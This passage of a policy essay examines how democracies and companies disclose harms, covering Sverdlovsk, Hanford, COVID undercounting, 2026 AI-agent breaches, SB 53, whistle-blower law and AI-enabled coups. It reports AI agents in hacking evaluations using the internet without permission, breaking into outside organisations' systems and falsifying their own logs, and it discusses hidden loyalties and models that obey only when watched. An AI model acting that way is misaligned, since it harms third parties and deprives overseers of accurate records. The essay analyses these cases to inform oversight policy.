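Sen himself accepted another limit in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), where he and Jean Drèze estimated that India's higher ordinary death rate accounted for more deaths every eight years or so than China's famine had. Newspapers cover a famine because it is sudden and easy to photograph, while chronic hunger rarely makes the front page. An AI system that shut down a hospital would get the same attention as a famine, but one that wrongly refused a few more benefit claims each month probably would not.

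### Sverdlovsk, Chernobyl and Hanford

On 2 April 1979 a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. Officials blamed infected meat, and the KGB seized hospital records. Two pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, knew the official explanation was false and hid tissue samples and notes, but they could not publish their findings. American intelligence suspected the plant, but some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the meat story plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Meselson and his colleagues then interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), they reported that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

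The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April. By then a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation and Sweden was asking questions. Concealment had also made the accident more likely. An accident at a similar reactor near Leningrad in 1975 and tests in Lithuania in 1983 had exposed weaknesses in the design, but *INSAG-7*, a 1992 report by an international advisory group, found that the operators had not received adequate warning.

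The Hanford plant in Washington State, which made plutonium for American nuclear weapons, released several hundred thousand curies of radioactive iodine, mostly between 1944 and 1947. In December 1949 its operators deliberately released about 8,000 curies in a military experiment later known as the Green Run. Nobody warned the families downwind, who drank milk from local cows. The Department of Energy published about 19,000 pages of records in February 1986, after campaigners and local journalists pressed for them. The extent of the harm is uncertain. A federal study of 3,440 people who had lived nearby as children found no link between their estimated doses and thyroid disease.

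The Green Run stayed secret for 36 years, nearly three times as long as the truth about Sverdlovsk, even though the United States had free elections and a free press. Military classification stopped the information at the second step of the chain, so it never reached the later steps. American institutions helped only once people outside the plant began asking for documents, because the law gave them a right to request records and newspapers could print what they found. Soviet citizens had to wait until a foreign detector picked up an accident or the regime ended.

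Much military AI is also classified, so Hanford is a closer comparison than the famines Sen studied. Whether outsiders learn of a danger also depends on the physical evidence it leaves. Radiation crosses borders, and a break-in can leave traces in the victim's records, but a dangerous ability that a developer finds in an unreleased model may leave no trace outside the company.

### COVID-19 as a measured test

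The pandemic allowed researchers to compare what governments reported with an independent estimate. Excess mortality is the number of deaths from all causes minus the number that earlier years would lead one to expect. Dividing it by reported COVID-19 deaths gives a rough measure of undercounting:

Undercount ratio = excess deaths ÷ reported COVID-19 deaths

A ratio of excess deaths to reported COVID-19 deaths near 1 suggests an accurate count. A high ratio can mean that officials hid deaths, that they lacked the tests and records to find them, or that the pandemic killed people indirectly. In 2022 the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated 14.9 million excess deaths worldwide for 2020 and 2021, against 5.4 million reported, a ratio of 2.8. Its estimates imply a ratio of about 1.1 for the United States, 3.5 for Russia, 7 for Indonesia and 10 for India, whose government rejected the WHO's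 estimate.

Autocracies reported fewer COVID-19 deaths than democracies, which seemed to show that they had handled the pandemic better. In *Does 'Data Fudging' Explain the Autocratic Advantage?* (2022), Neumayer and Plümper found that the gap between excess and reported deaths was also larger in autocracies, and concluded that undercounting probably explains the apparent advantage. Simon Wigley's *Regime Type and Data Manipulation* (2024) covers nearly all sovereign states and uses three indicators of manipulation. More democratic countries scored lower on all three after Wigley adjusted for causes of honest error. The best predictors of deliberate undercounting were a lack of independent opposition parties and a lack of free and fair elections.

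Missing data limit these results. Ariel Karlinsky and Dmitry Kobak's *Tracking Excess Mortality Across Countries* (2021), which found that Tajikistan had undercounted by a factor of about 100, has usable death records for only 103 countries and territories. Researchers have to rely on models for countries that publish no records, including some of the most secretive. Poor record-keeping is also hard to distinguish from deceit, and Indonesia's high ratio shows that an electoral democracy can miss most of its deaths. The choice of democracy index affects the comparison too, since V-Dem classes India as an electoral autocracy while many Indians and some scholars do not.

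Democracies also concealed Covid deaths, but some corrected the record. New York's attorney general reported in January 2021 that the state health department might have undercounted nursing-home deaths by as much as half, and the department added thousands of deaths to its count within hours. She belonged to the governor's party but was elected separately. Peru raised its official toll from about 69,000 to 180,000 that May, on the advice of an expert panel. It also had one of the world's highest death rates, so an honest count did not mean the government had protected people. The studies support the claim that democracies report more truthfully, but they provide much less evidence on which regimes saved more lives.

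### How the AI incidents of 2026 became public

Around 11 July 2026, OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May one of its teams had seen agents communicating and using the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what those observations meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

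According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face was the first to tell the public, announcing on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. It said it had informed the police but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. The next day the company connected the activity to Hugging Face, and on 21 July it said so publicly. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

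OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, beginning in April. The two organisations that Anthropic was able to contact had not noticed the break-ins. Without OpenAI's disclosure, they might have stayed unknown for much longer.

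| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | When the public learned | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From about 11 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic's test breaches | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic, which told its victims from 27 July |
| Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
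| German website | May | Not public | September | Reuters |

Of the cases with a full record, the Australian one was the slowest to come to light. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a government portal for health statistics on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company did not write to the agency responsible until 10 September, 83 days after the event. It sent the message to a mailbox for public tip-offs, where nobody read it for about 36 hours. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patients' records, and ministers called the impact minor.

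The Australian government then spent two weeks deciding what to say. Officials rated the incident as low impact, and the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that he ordered an urgent review. The officials' emails became public because a senator from outside the governing party asked for them and the minister tabled almost 100 pages in parliament.

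No AI law required OpenAI or Anthropic to disclose any of this. Executives of both companies told the Australian parliament on 6 October that notifying governments was at their discretion (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*). OpenAI's Jason Kwon said the company had been trying to devise its own standard and that society's representatives should make more of these decisions. In November Albanese promised a bill in 2027 that would make incident reports compulsory and create a regulator with the power to impose large penalties (The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). The promise came 47 days after the public disclosure, which is quick, but the law does not yet exist.

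### Why California's reporting law did not apply

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

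The threshold is high because three of the law's categories depend on severe harm. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, lists them as theft of or tampering with a model that causes death or injury, loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes a fourth category, which covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round safety controls. The agents at OpenAI might have met that description because they had falsified some of their activity logs, but the category excludes behaviour during an evaluation. The exclusion makes sense for ordinary tests, in which researchers try to provoke deception and would otherwise have to report it every time they succeeded, but much less sense once a test has reached another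 company's servers.

A broader definition could have given California earlier warning. If the law had required a report within 15 days of the first unauthorised internet access that staff noticed in May, the state would have heard by mid-June, about a month before the intrusion. A broader definition would not have sped up OpenAI's July statement, which came one day after the company connected its agents to the attack. OpenAI has since asked California to widen SB 53 to require monitoring for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That wording might still not cover warning signs confined to the developer's own systems, as those in May largely were.

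Voters may not see a report even after it reaches the state. California exempts these reports from its public-records law and publishes only an anonymised yearly summary (*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*). Confidentiality probably makes companies franker, but it leaves citizens dependent on officials to act on the reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, defends the law's basic approach of letting developers design their own safety practices and having the state verify them, but adds that California still needs to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

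The law's publication duties help outsiders check whether AI companies keep their commitments. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). This is a critic's allegation, but it was possible only because the law required OpenAI to publish its commitments.

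The best independent account of the Hugging Face attack also depended on OpenAI's permission. The company let METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, investigate activity from 26 June to 13 July. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to assess its safeguards or how well it had handled the incident. Their report is a valuable account of what the agents did, but it contains little about what OpenAI's managers knew in May. California's attorney general has since opened an investigation, which could go further.

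### Protection for people who speak up

An employee who saw the signs in May could have warned the authorities, but American law would have given them uncertain protection. Federal law protects whistle-blowers through separate statutes for different subjects. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers people who report fraud at listed companies. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 rewards tips about violations of securities law with 10 to 30% of the money collected in large cases. A researcher who considers a model dangerous may have no legal violation to report. Thirteen current and former employees of leading AI companies made this complaint in a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

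Contracts can also silence people. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements put departing employees at risk of losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after the news site Vox published them. In 2025, the Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with support from both parties. It would override such contracts and protect people who report serious AI dangers, even where no law has been broken.

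| Law | Who it protects | Must the danger be illegal? | Does it protect talking to the press? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal statutes | Varies, mostly people who report fraud or another listed offence | Usually | Usually not |
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks | No, but it must be a specific and substantial catastrophic danger | No |
| New York labour law | Employees, former employees and contractors | No, a substantial and specific danger to public safety is enough | No |
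| EU whistle-blower directive | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Yes, a breach of listed EU laws, which include the AI Act | Yes, if authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent |

SB 53 lets employees sue a developer that retaliates against them, but its coverage is narrow. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* points out that it protects staff responsible for dealing with the risk of critical incidents, and that the state will need whistle-blowers to learn whether companies are obeying the law. An engineer who maintains servers might have been the first to see odd traffic and yet not be covered. SB 53 also sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, about as high as Obernolte and Trahan's federal draft did. Few people could have shown in May that what they saw was that dangerous.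 California's general labour law protects all employees who report a suspected legal violation, but they would still have to identify one.

European law protects more people, including, in some cases, those who go to a journalist. It also makes the employer prove that a dismissal was not retaliation. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission. It is doubtful whether the law covers an experimental model that a company tests in California and never sells in Europe. An internal model of that kind drove the Hugging Face attack.

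### What weaker public institutions would remove

The press is the public's main way of hearing about incidents that neither company nor government wants to disclose. Reuters uncovered the German case, and Vox exposed OpenAI's exit contracts. The public would lose this source if press freedom declined further in the United States, where V-Dem already records a sharp drop in freedom of expression. Reporters need sources who trust them to keep their identities secret. In April 2025 the Justice Department withdrew a rule that had largely stopped prosecutors from seizing journalists' records in leak investigations. Attorney General Pam Bondi argued that leaks of sensitive information endangered national security and undermined the president's policies. A government is entitled to protect some secrets, but an official with evidence that a military AI system had failed would now have more reason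 to keep quiet.

Inspectors general work inside government agencies, investigate the government's conduct and can read classified files. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had misused its power to demand telephone and financial records without a judge's approval. An AI system that analysed such records at scale would need the same kind of scrutiny. When Trump dismissed inspectors general across the government in January 2025, the White House cited changing priorities, and he called such dismissals common. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law requiring notice to Congress, but did not reinstate them. Inspectors whom the president can remove may still do honest work, but they have reason to avoid the subjects that matter most to him. They could not have helped with Hugging Face, because they have no general power to investigate private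 developers.

Public science helps bring AI's harms to light. Government statisticians count deaths and jobs, federal testers examine models, and academics with public grants can check companies' claims. In August 2025 Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report, alleging without evidence that the figures had been rigged. If her successors hesitate to publish bad news, the country will find it harder to tell whether AI is displacing workers. Congress has protected some of this capacity by rejecting most of a proposal to cut the National Science Foundation's 2026 budget by more than half.

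### Whether company secrecy matters more than the regime

One objection is that democracy matters little here, because companies hide their faults everywhere. The events of May 2026 support this objection. American voters, courts and newspapers did nothing about the warning signs at OpenAI because nobody outside the company knew about them. Democracies also protect trade secrets and private property, which makes it harder for officials to demand a company's files. An authoritarian state may face fewer obstacles. Since November 2025, China's internet regulator has required network operators to report major cybersecurity incidents within hours, while the United States has no general duty to report dangerous AI behaviour.

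Even when an accident is reported to the government, the public may not learn of it. The Soviet authorities knew about Sverdlovsk within days, which helped them hide it. China's rules may well help its officials contain an accident quickly, but a citizen who suspects that the officials caused it has no opposition party or independent newspaper to turn to. Australia had no AI reporting law, yet OpenAI's executives were answering questions at a public hearing within two weeks of Albanese's announcement. Two months after the announcement, the government had to release emails about its own delays.

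Company secrecy explains the late discovery of the 2026 incidents better than the decline in American democratic quality does. SB 53's gaps came from a compromise in California, where elections and courts work normally. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 that would have required outside audits, partly because critics considered the dangers it addressed hypothetical. The national decline matters more for what happens next. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for records of the attack and got little. A committee willing to use its subpoena power could demand the messages from May that METR and Redwood agreed not to pursue.

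## How advanced AI could remove checks on power, and who should control it

Weak checks on the American executive affect how the government treats AI companies and how soon the public hears of their accidents. AI could also weaken checks on power. One of the oldest limits on a ruler is that soldiers, police officers and officials can refuse orders, and governments may soon give much of these people's work to AI.

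### Why rulers need people who can refuse

David Hume wrote in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that "force is always on the side of the governed". A tyrant might drive his subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards by their opinion. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to modern states. An elected leader who wanted to become a dictator would need the army, the police and the bureaucracy, and people in each might refuse to cooperate. Workers could also make a coup less profitable by resisting it.

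On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out of the chamber and that he had not complied. Yoon denied giving the order. The lawmakers voted the decree down within about three hours.

One person's refusal is often not enough to stop an order from being carried out. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army court-martialled him, and his unit entered the city under another commander.

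Replacing people with obedient software makes a plot less likely to fail because someone refuses to take part. Suppose a plot needs 100 people and each has an independent 95% chance of obeying. The chance that all of them obey is 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.6%. If software that always obeys replaces 90 of them, the chance rises to 0.95¹⁰, about 60%. This calculation overstates how well human refusal protects against a plot, because a plot can survive some refusals and people do not decide independently. In *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of coups, Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers tend to join whichever side they expect to win.

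Refusal also protects people in everyday dealings with the state. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note that stops his medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. A human warden has to fear that the prisoner will sue him, and if the prisoner does, the state will probably pay. If an AI system runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner may have nobody to sue, because the AI is not a "person" under the civil-rights statute, it deceived the medical staff, and in some states the government itself is immune.

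People carry out illegal orders too, though, and a developer could train AI to refuse such orders more reliably than a frightened conscript would. The danger comes from AI that does whatever its user wants. O'Keefe and colleagues call such systems "AI henchmen", which obey the law mainly to keep their user out of trouble.

### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research nonprofit Forethought, describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. In each, AI replaces human cooperation the group would otherwise need. The group could be a president's circle, a few military officers or the leaders of an AI company.

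The most open way to remove checks on power is to make AI systems in the armed forces and civil service loyal to one leader. A government might start automating for ordinary reasons, such as cost or speed, but the leader would need the agreement of fewer people each time AI replaced someone. Prior democratic backsliding matters most here because a legislature can normally refuse to fund such systems or require them to obey the law over the leader. If Congress has stopped asking questions and the president can dismiss inspectors general and agency heads, few people can object in time to stop the change.

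Americans already disagree about how openly anyone may encourage soldiers to refuse orders. In November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress published a video reminding troops that they could refuse illegal orders. Trump called it seditious. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tried to reduce the retirement rank of one of them, Senator Mark Kelly, arguing that he had undermined military discipline. A federal judge blocked the penalty in February 2026.

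An AI system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve the government agency that used it but would secretly favour someone else, such as a company executive or a foreign state. If several ministries and the army relied on that system, the person or state it favoured could gain influence over all of them at once. Democratic backsliding probably changes this danger least, because the loyalty could be introduced inside a company, where public oversight was weak even before 2025, and because any president has a strong motive to look for loyalties to other people. But if the loyalty favoured the president's own circle, the government's testers would be investigating people who could dismiss their superiors.

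A group could also gain exclusive access to AI far more capable than anyone else's. The system could do the work of a vast expert staff, helping the group plan, break into computer networks or design weapons, while its opponents had only older tools. Competitive elections do little to prevent this if voters don't know the system exists. Democratic backsliding makes the secret easier to keep, because an administration can classify the programme and a passive congressional committee will not demand a briefing. Backsliding also makes it easier for a president to share early access with allies while denying it to Congress and the courts.

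Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so the case for all three routes rests on reasoning about future systems. Software cannot occupy a parliament without robots or people, so gradual change is more plausible than a sudden takeover. AI would first do the desk work of choosing targets, reading messages and drafting orders, and commanders would need fewer people for the remaining work.

The three dangers also partly offset one another. A ruler who relies on a company's AI depends on that company and has to worry that someone else secretly controls the AI.

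### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best measured evidence that AI strengthens a government's political control comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied facial recognition, which identifies people in camera footage. They combined 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with nearly three million government purchasing contracts, and identified 7,837 Chinese companies that make the technology. One police contract in Heilongjiang Province required a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

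When unrest in a prefecture (roughly a large city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, local police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it.

Something else, such as a local economic slump, might have caused both the unrest and the police purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect using unrest predicted from the weather. Thunder or heavy rain can change whether people gather in one city on a day when others are protesting elsewhere in China, but weather alone did not predict police purchases. This method gave a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38.

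They then tested whether the technology worked. Comparing unrest in places with more and less police AI would be misleading, because places that expect trouble buy more of it. Instead, they measured how strongly protest-friendly weather raised unrest in each kind of place:

Unrest = β₁ × A + β₂ × W + β₃ × (W × A) + other factors

Here A is the stock of AI that the police had already bought and W is the unrest predicted from the weather, both measured in standard deviations from the average. The main estimates are about 0.92 for β₂ and −0.23 for β₃. A one-unit rise in W therefore adds 0.92 units of unrest where the stock is average, but only 0.69 where the stock is one unit higher, which is 25% less. Because β₁ is close to zero, the stock makes almost no difference in a quarter with average weather. The technology seems to reduce surges of protest without lowering the usual level.

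The effect of AI alone is only moderately certain because two of the four estimates miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Facial recognition combined with high-resolution cameras had a stronger effect, reducing the influence of the weather by more than half. Cameras alone had no clear effect, and neither did AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools. That last result counts against the explanation that well-run cities both buy more technology and have fewer protests.

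Police departments that bought the technology also hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This is early evidence that AI is replacing some of the officers on the street who could have refused an order.

The purchases helped the companies too. Within two years of its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%. Some were for commercial customers. The companies also became more likely to export, although this result is based on only 176 export deals. The software counts are a rough measure of innovation, because the program that sorted products by type of customer had a median accuracy of 72%, and most products were small advances.

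Beraja and colleagues describe a cycle in which the regime's spending on tools of control funds innovation, and the innovation strengthens the regime. They do not claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its success in AI. They also could not measure whether the money spent on facial recognition held back other kinds of AI.

These results apply only partly to the United States. Cameras can identify protesters in Chicago as well as in Shanghai, and American companies can also use police money to improve their products. But American protesters can sue, newspapers can expose surveillance purchases, and voters can vote out a mayor, so a local government may respond to protest by changing its policy instead of buying more surveillance. The data also end in 2020 and cover one technology, so they are weak evidence about AI agents that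 read messages or plan operations.

### American surveillance in 2025 and 2026

Federal agencies have used AI widely in immigration enforcement. In June 2025, the news site 404 Media revealed that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers were using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares people's faces with government photographs. According to an internal document it later published, people could not refuse a scan, and the government would keep the pictures, including those of citizens, for 15 years. Illinois and Chicago alleged in a January 2026 lawsuit that officers had used the app more than 100,000 times. The Department of Homeland Security calls the app a lawful tool for accurately checking identity and immigration status.

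The same month, 404 Media described ELITE, a tool that the software company Palantir made for ICE. It marks possible deportation targets on a map, opens a file on each person and scores how likely the listed address is to be correct. Finding people who can legally be deported is ordinary police work, and better information can prevent raids on the wrong house. The tool would also help a government that wanted to find its critics.

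One programme has come closer to that. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. The administration argued that supporters of terrorism have no right to stay in the country. In September 2025 a federal judge in Boston ruled that officials had unlawfully targeted non-citizens for their political speech. It is unclear what role AI played, because witnesses described a team of human analysts working through more than 5,000 names, most of them from a private website.

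Surveillance could also discourage government employees from refusing orders. Reuters reported in April 2025, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team was using AI to look for messages hostile to Trump or Musk. The agency denied working with the team to use AI in personnel decisions. If the report is accurate, employees who used email to object to an order had reason to fear that software would flag them.

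The administration weakened some of the bodies that would normally examine such programmes. In January 2025 Trump removed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left it with too few members to make formal decisions. In March Homeland Security dismissed most of the staff of its civil-rights office, saying it had obstructed immigration enforcement. The cuts came before Mobile Fortify became public, but that doesn't prove they made the app possible. The administration wanted faster deportations and less internal resistance, and might have introduced the app anyway. ICE had also used facial recognition under earlier presidents.

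### The feedback loop and what could break it

If weaker checks allow wider use of AI by the state, and wider use weakens the checks further, a small initial loss can grow. Let d be the first loss of checks, a the extra AI use that each unit of loss permits, and b the further loss that each unit of use causes. Then

Total loss = d ÷ (1 − a × b)

The formula holds when a × b is less than 1. The final loss is twice the first at 0.5 and ten times the first at 0.9. If a × b is 1 or more, the loss continues until something else stops it.

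Nobody has estimated these quantities for the United States. The Chinese study provides some evidence about b, since public protest is a check on government and police AI reduced it. It provides almost none about a, because China's rulers faced few formal checks throughout the period. In the United States, oversight has weakened while use has widened, as would be expected from the loop, but a single determined administration could also produce both. The loop is therefore a plausible danger, but only one part of it has been measured well.

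The history of American surveillance also shows that such a cycle can stop. After the Watergate scandal, a Senate committee led by Frank Church exposed decades of spying on civil-rights leaders and other dissenters. In 1978 Congress required intelligence agencies to get approval from a special court before wiretapping people in the United States for foreign intelligence. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk, and Congress ended that programme in 2015. Both corrections came late, and the second began when one person with access to the secrets decided to disclose them, which the government considers a crime. An AI system doing the same work might never have disclosed the programme.

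Congress could reduce *a* by requiring agencies to get a warrant or specific approval before they use a new surveillance tool, no matter how weak the other checks become. It could also limit the data they can obtain. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying records they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, but the Senate did not pass it.

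Reducing b means protecting the people and institutions that surveillance could intimidate, for example by barring agencies from using AI to search employees' messages for political views. Permanent logs of what government AI did would help courts and inspectors, provided the agency under investigation could not delete them. A change of ruling party can also break the cycle, but only if the new government is willing to give up the tools it inherits.

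### One government project or several private ones

The US government could also lead the development of advanced AI instead of only buying it from companies. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). Supporters of such a project want the public to control a technology this powerful, and they hope that a single project would be safer than competing companies and would keep the United States ahead of China.

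The case for a single project is strongest on security. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) concludes that a developer would need government help to withstand the most capable state hackers. A single project could concentrate its guards and staff with security clearances at a few sites. But it would also give spies one obvious target, and at least two physicists on the Manhattan Project, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, passed information about the bomb to the Soviet Union.

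A single project would also end the race that gives each American company a reason to shorten its testing, but it could make the race with China worse. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that Beijing would see an American Manhattan Project as a bid for dominance and might try to sabotage it. Whether a single project would reduce racing overall therefore depends mostly on China's response.

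Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that abuse of power is less likely with several projects than with one. If one company's model helps a faction break the law, rivals with similar models can detect the attempt or help the faction's opponents. A single project would remove that protection and, by design, give its leaders exclusive access. Hadshar and Davidson find the effects on racing and security unclear, and oppose a single project mainly because it would concentrate power.

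Accountability depends more on how well democracy is working. Private developers answer to shareholders and customers, and may tell the public little, as the incidents of 2026 showed. In principle, officials who run a public project answer to Congress, which pays for it, but this works only if Congress monitors the project. During the Manhattan Project, only a few members knew what the money was for, and Harry Truman was not fully informed until he became president. Congress later put atomic energy under a civilian commission whose members the president could remove only for cause. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably could not give the leaders of an AGI commission the same protection.

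| Question | Better choice with strong checks | Better choice with weak checks |
|---|---|---|
| Security from theft | One project, by a little | One project, by a little, though outsiders could not confirm it |
| Less racing | Unclear | Unclear |
| Less abuse of power | Several projects | Several projects, by a wide margin |
| Accountability | One project, if Congress and the courts can inspect it | Several projects |

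In a country with an assertive legislature, independent inspectors and courts that can see classified evidence, a public project would be a reasonable choice for someone who worries most about theft. In the United States as V-Dem and Bright Line Watch now describe it, the case is stronger for having several developers, with government help on security and binding public rules. That arrangement protects against abuse only if the companies remain independent. If the president can threaten each of them with the loss of contracts, as he did with Anthropic, he may control several projects almost as easily as one.

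### AI that refuses illegal orders

O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require AI agents in high-stakes roles, above all in government, to refuse to follow illegal orders or use illegal methods. A "law-following AI" would serve its user only within the law, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Current models can read and reason about legal texts with some reliability, so programmers would not have to translate every statute into code. An agent could look up the relevant rules and consult a human lawyer in hard cases.

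O'Keefe and colleagues propose excluding AI from some government jobs unless its developer can show that it rigorously follows the law. This would restore some of the checks on power that automation removes. Courts usually deal with an official's misconduct after the damage is done, and immunity or a pardon may protect the official even then, whereas an AI agent that refuses to break the law prevents the act. The FBI and the armed forces already apply a similar rule to people by rejecting applicants with certain criminal convictions.

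Anyone who builds an AI system to follow the law must decide whose reading of the law it will follow. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, ask whether such a system should stick to a statute's wording or consider the statute's purpose. In a weakened democracy, the choice between the president's reading and the courts' is more urgent. In February 2025 Trump ordered executive-branch employees to treat his and the attorney general's interpretations of the law as controlling, because the administration wanted the executive branch to take consistent legal positions. But an AI agent that followed the order literally would treat almost anything the president had approved as legal.

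Participants in the workshop discussed an alternative in which the agent predicts what a court would decide. This would restore an outside check, at least where the precedents are clear. It would be less useful for new questions, on which judges themselves disagree. It also could not stop backsliding by legal means. If Congress repealed a limit on surveillance, or the Supreme Court struck one down, a law-following agent would comply with the change.

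Strict obedience to the law has drawbacks too. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues points out that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules, and that legislators may have written some laws without expecting full enforcement. In war, an autonomous weapon that wrongly refused a lawful target could endanger the soldiers relying on it. International law requires commanders to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, a judgement no formula can settle. It makes sense to begin with clear prohibitions, such as those on rigging an election or arresting legislators for their votes, and leave closer judgements to people.

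Getting AI to refuse reliably is also a technical problem. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the proposal's technical limits and legal basis. A model might obey the law during tests and break it when nobody is watching, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified some of their logs. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) therefore want the government to verify that agents obey the law even when told not to before it gives them state power. This requires independent testers, so it is hardest to do where other checks have already weakened.

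### Shared access, published rules and the power of companies

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend giving several institutions access to the most capable AI, so that no small group has sole access. Congress's auditors could use it to examine millions of records from an agency's AI agents, too many for people to read in time. Judges could use it to check the government's technical claims.

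Congress has given up such expertise before, when it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 to save money. Access would also not lead Congress to check the president if its majority preferred not to, and each additional user would make theft a little easier. It would therefore be wiser to share tools for analysis and defence widely and to keep offensive hacking tools under the joint control of several officials.

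Published rules for model behaviour are easier to introduce, and some companies already have them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. The stated reason is that such seizures used to need many people's cooperation. Outsiders can compare a published rule with what a model does, and a company that makes a hidden exception breaks a public commitment. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general models, and Anthropic acknowledges that some specialised ones do not fully fit it. The versions governments use matter most here, so their rules should be public too, apart from operational details.

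All these limits could shift power from elected officials to the companies that build them into AI models, much as the Pentagon argued in its dispute with Anthropic. A developer would write the rule, train the model to apply it and decide which borderline requests to refuse. A company could also use its product to deflect responsibility. Some workshop participants feared that assigning legal duties to an AI agent would draw attention away from its developer.

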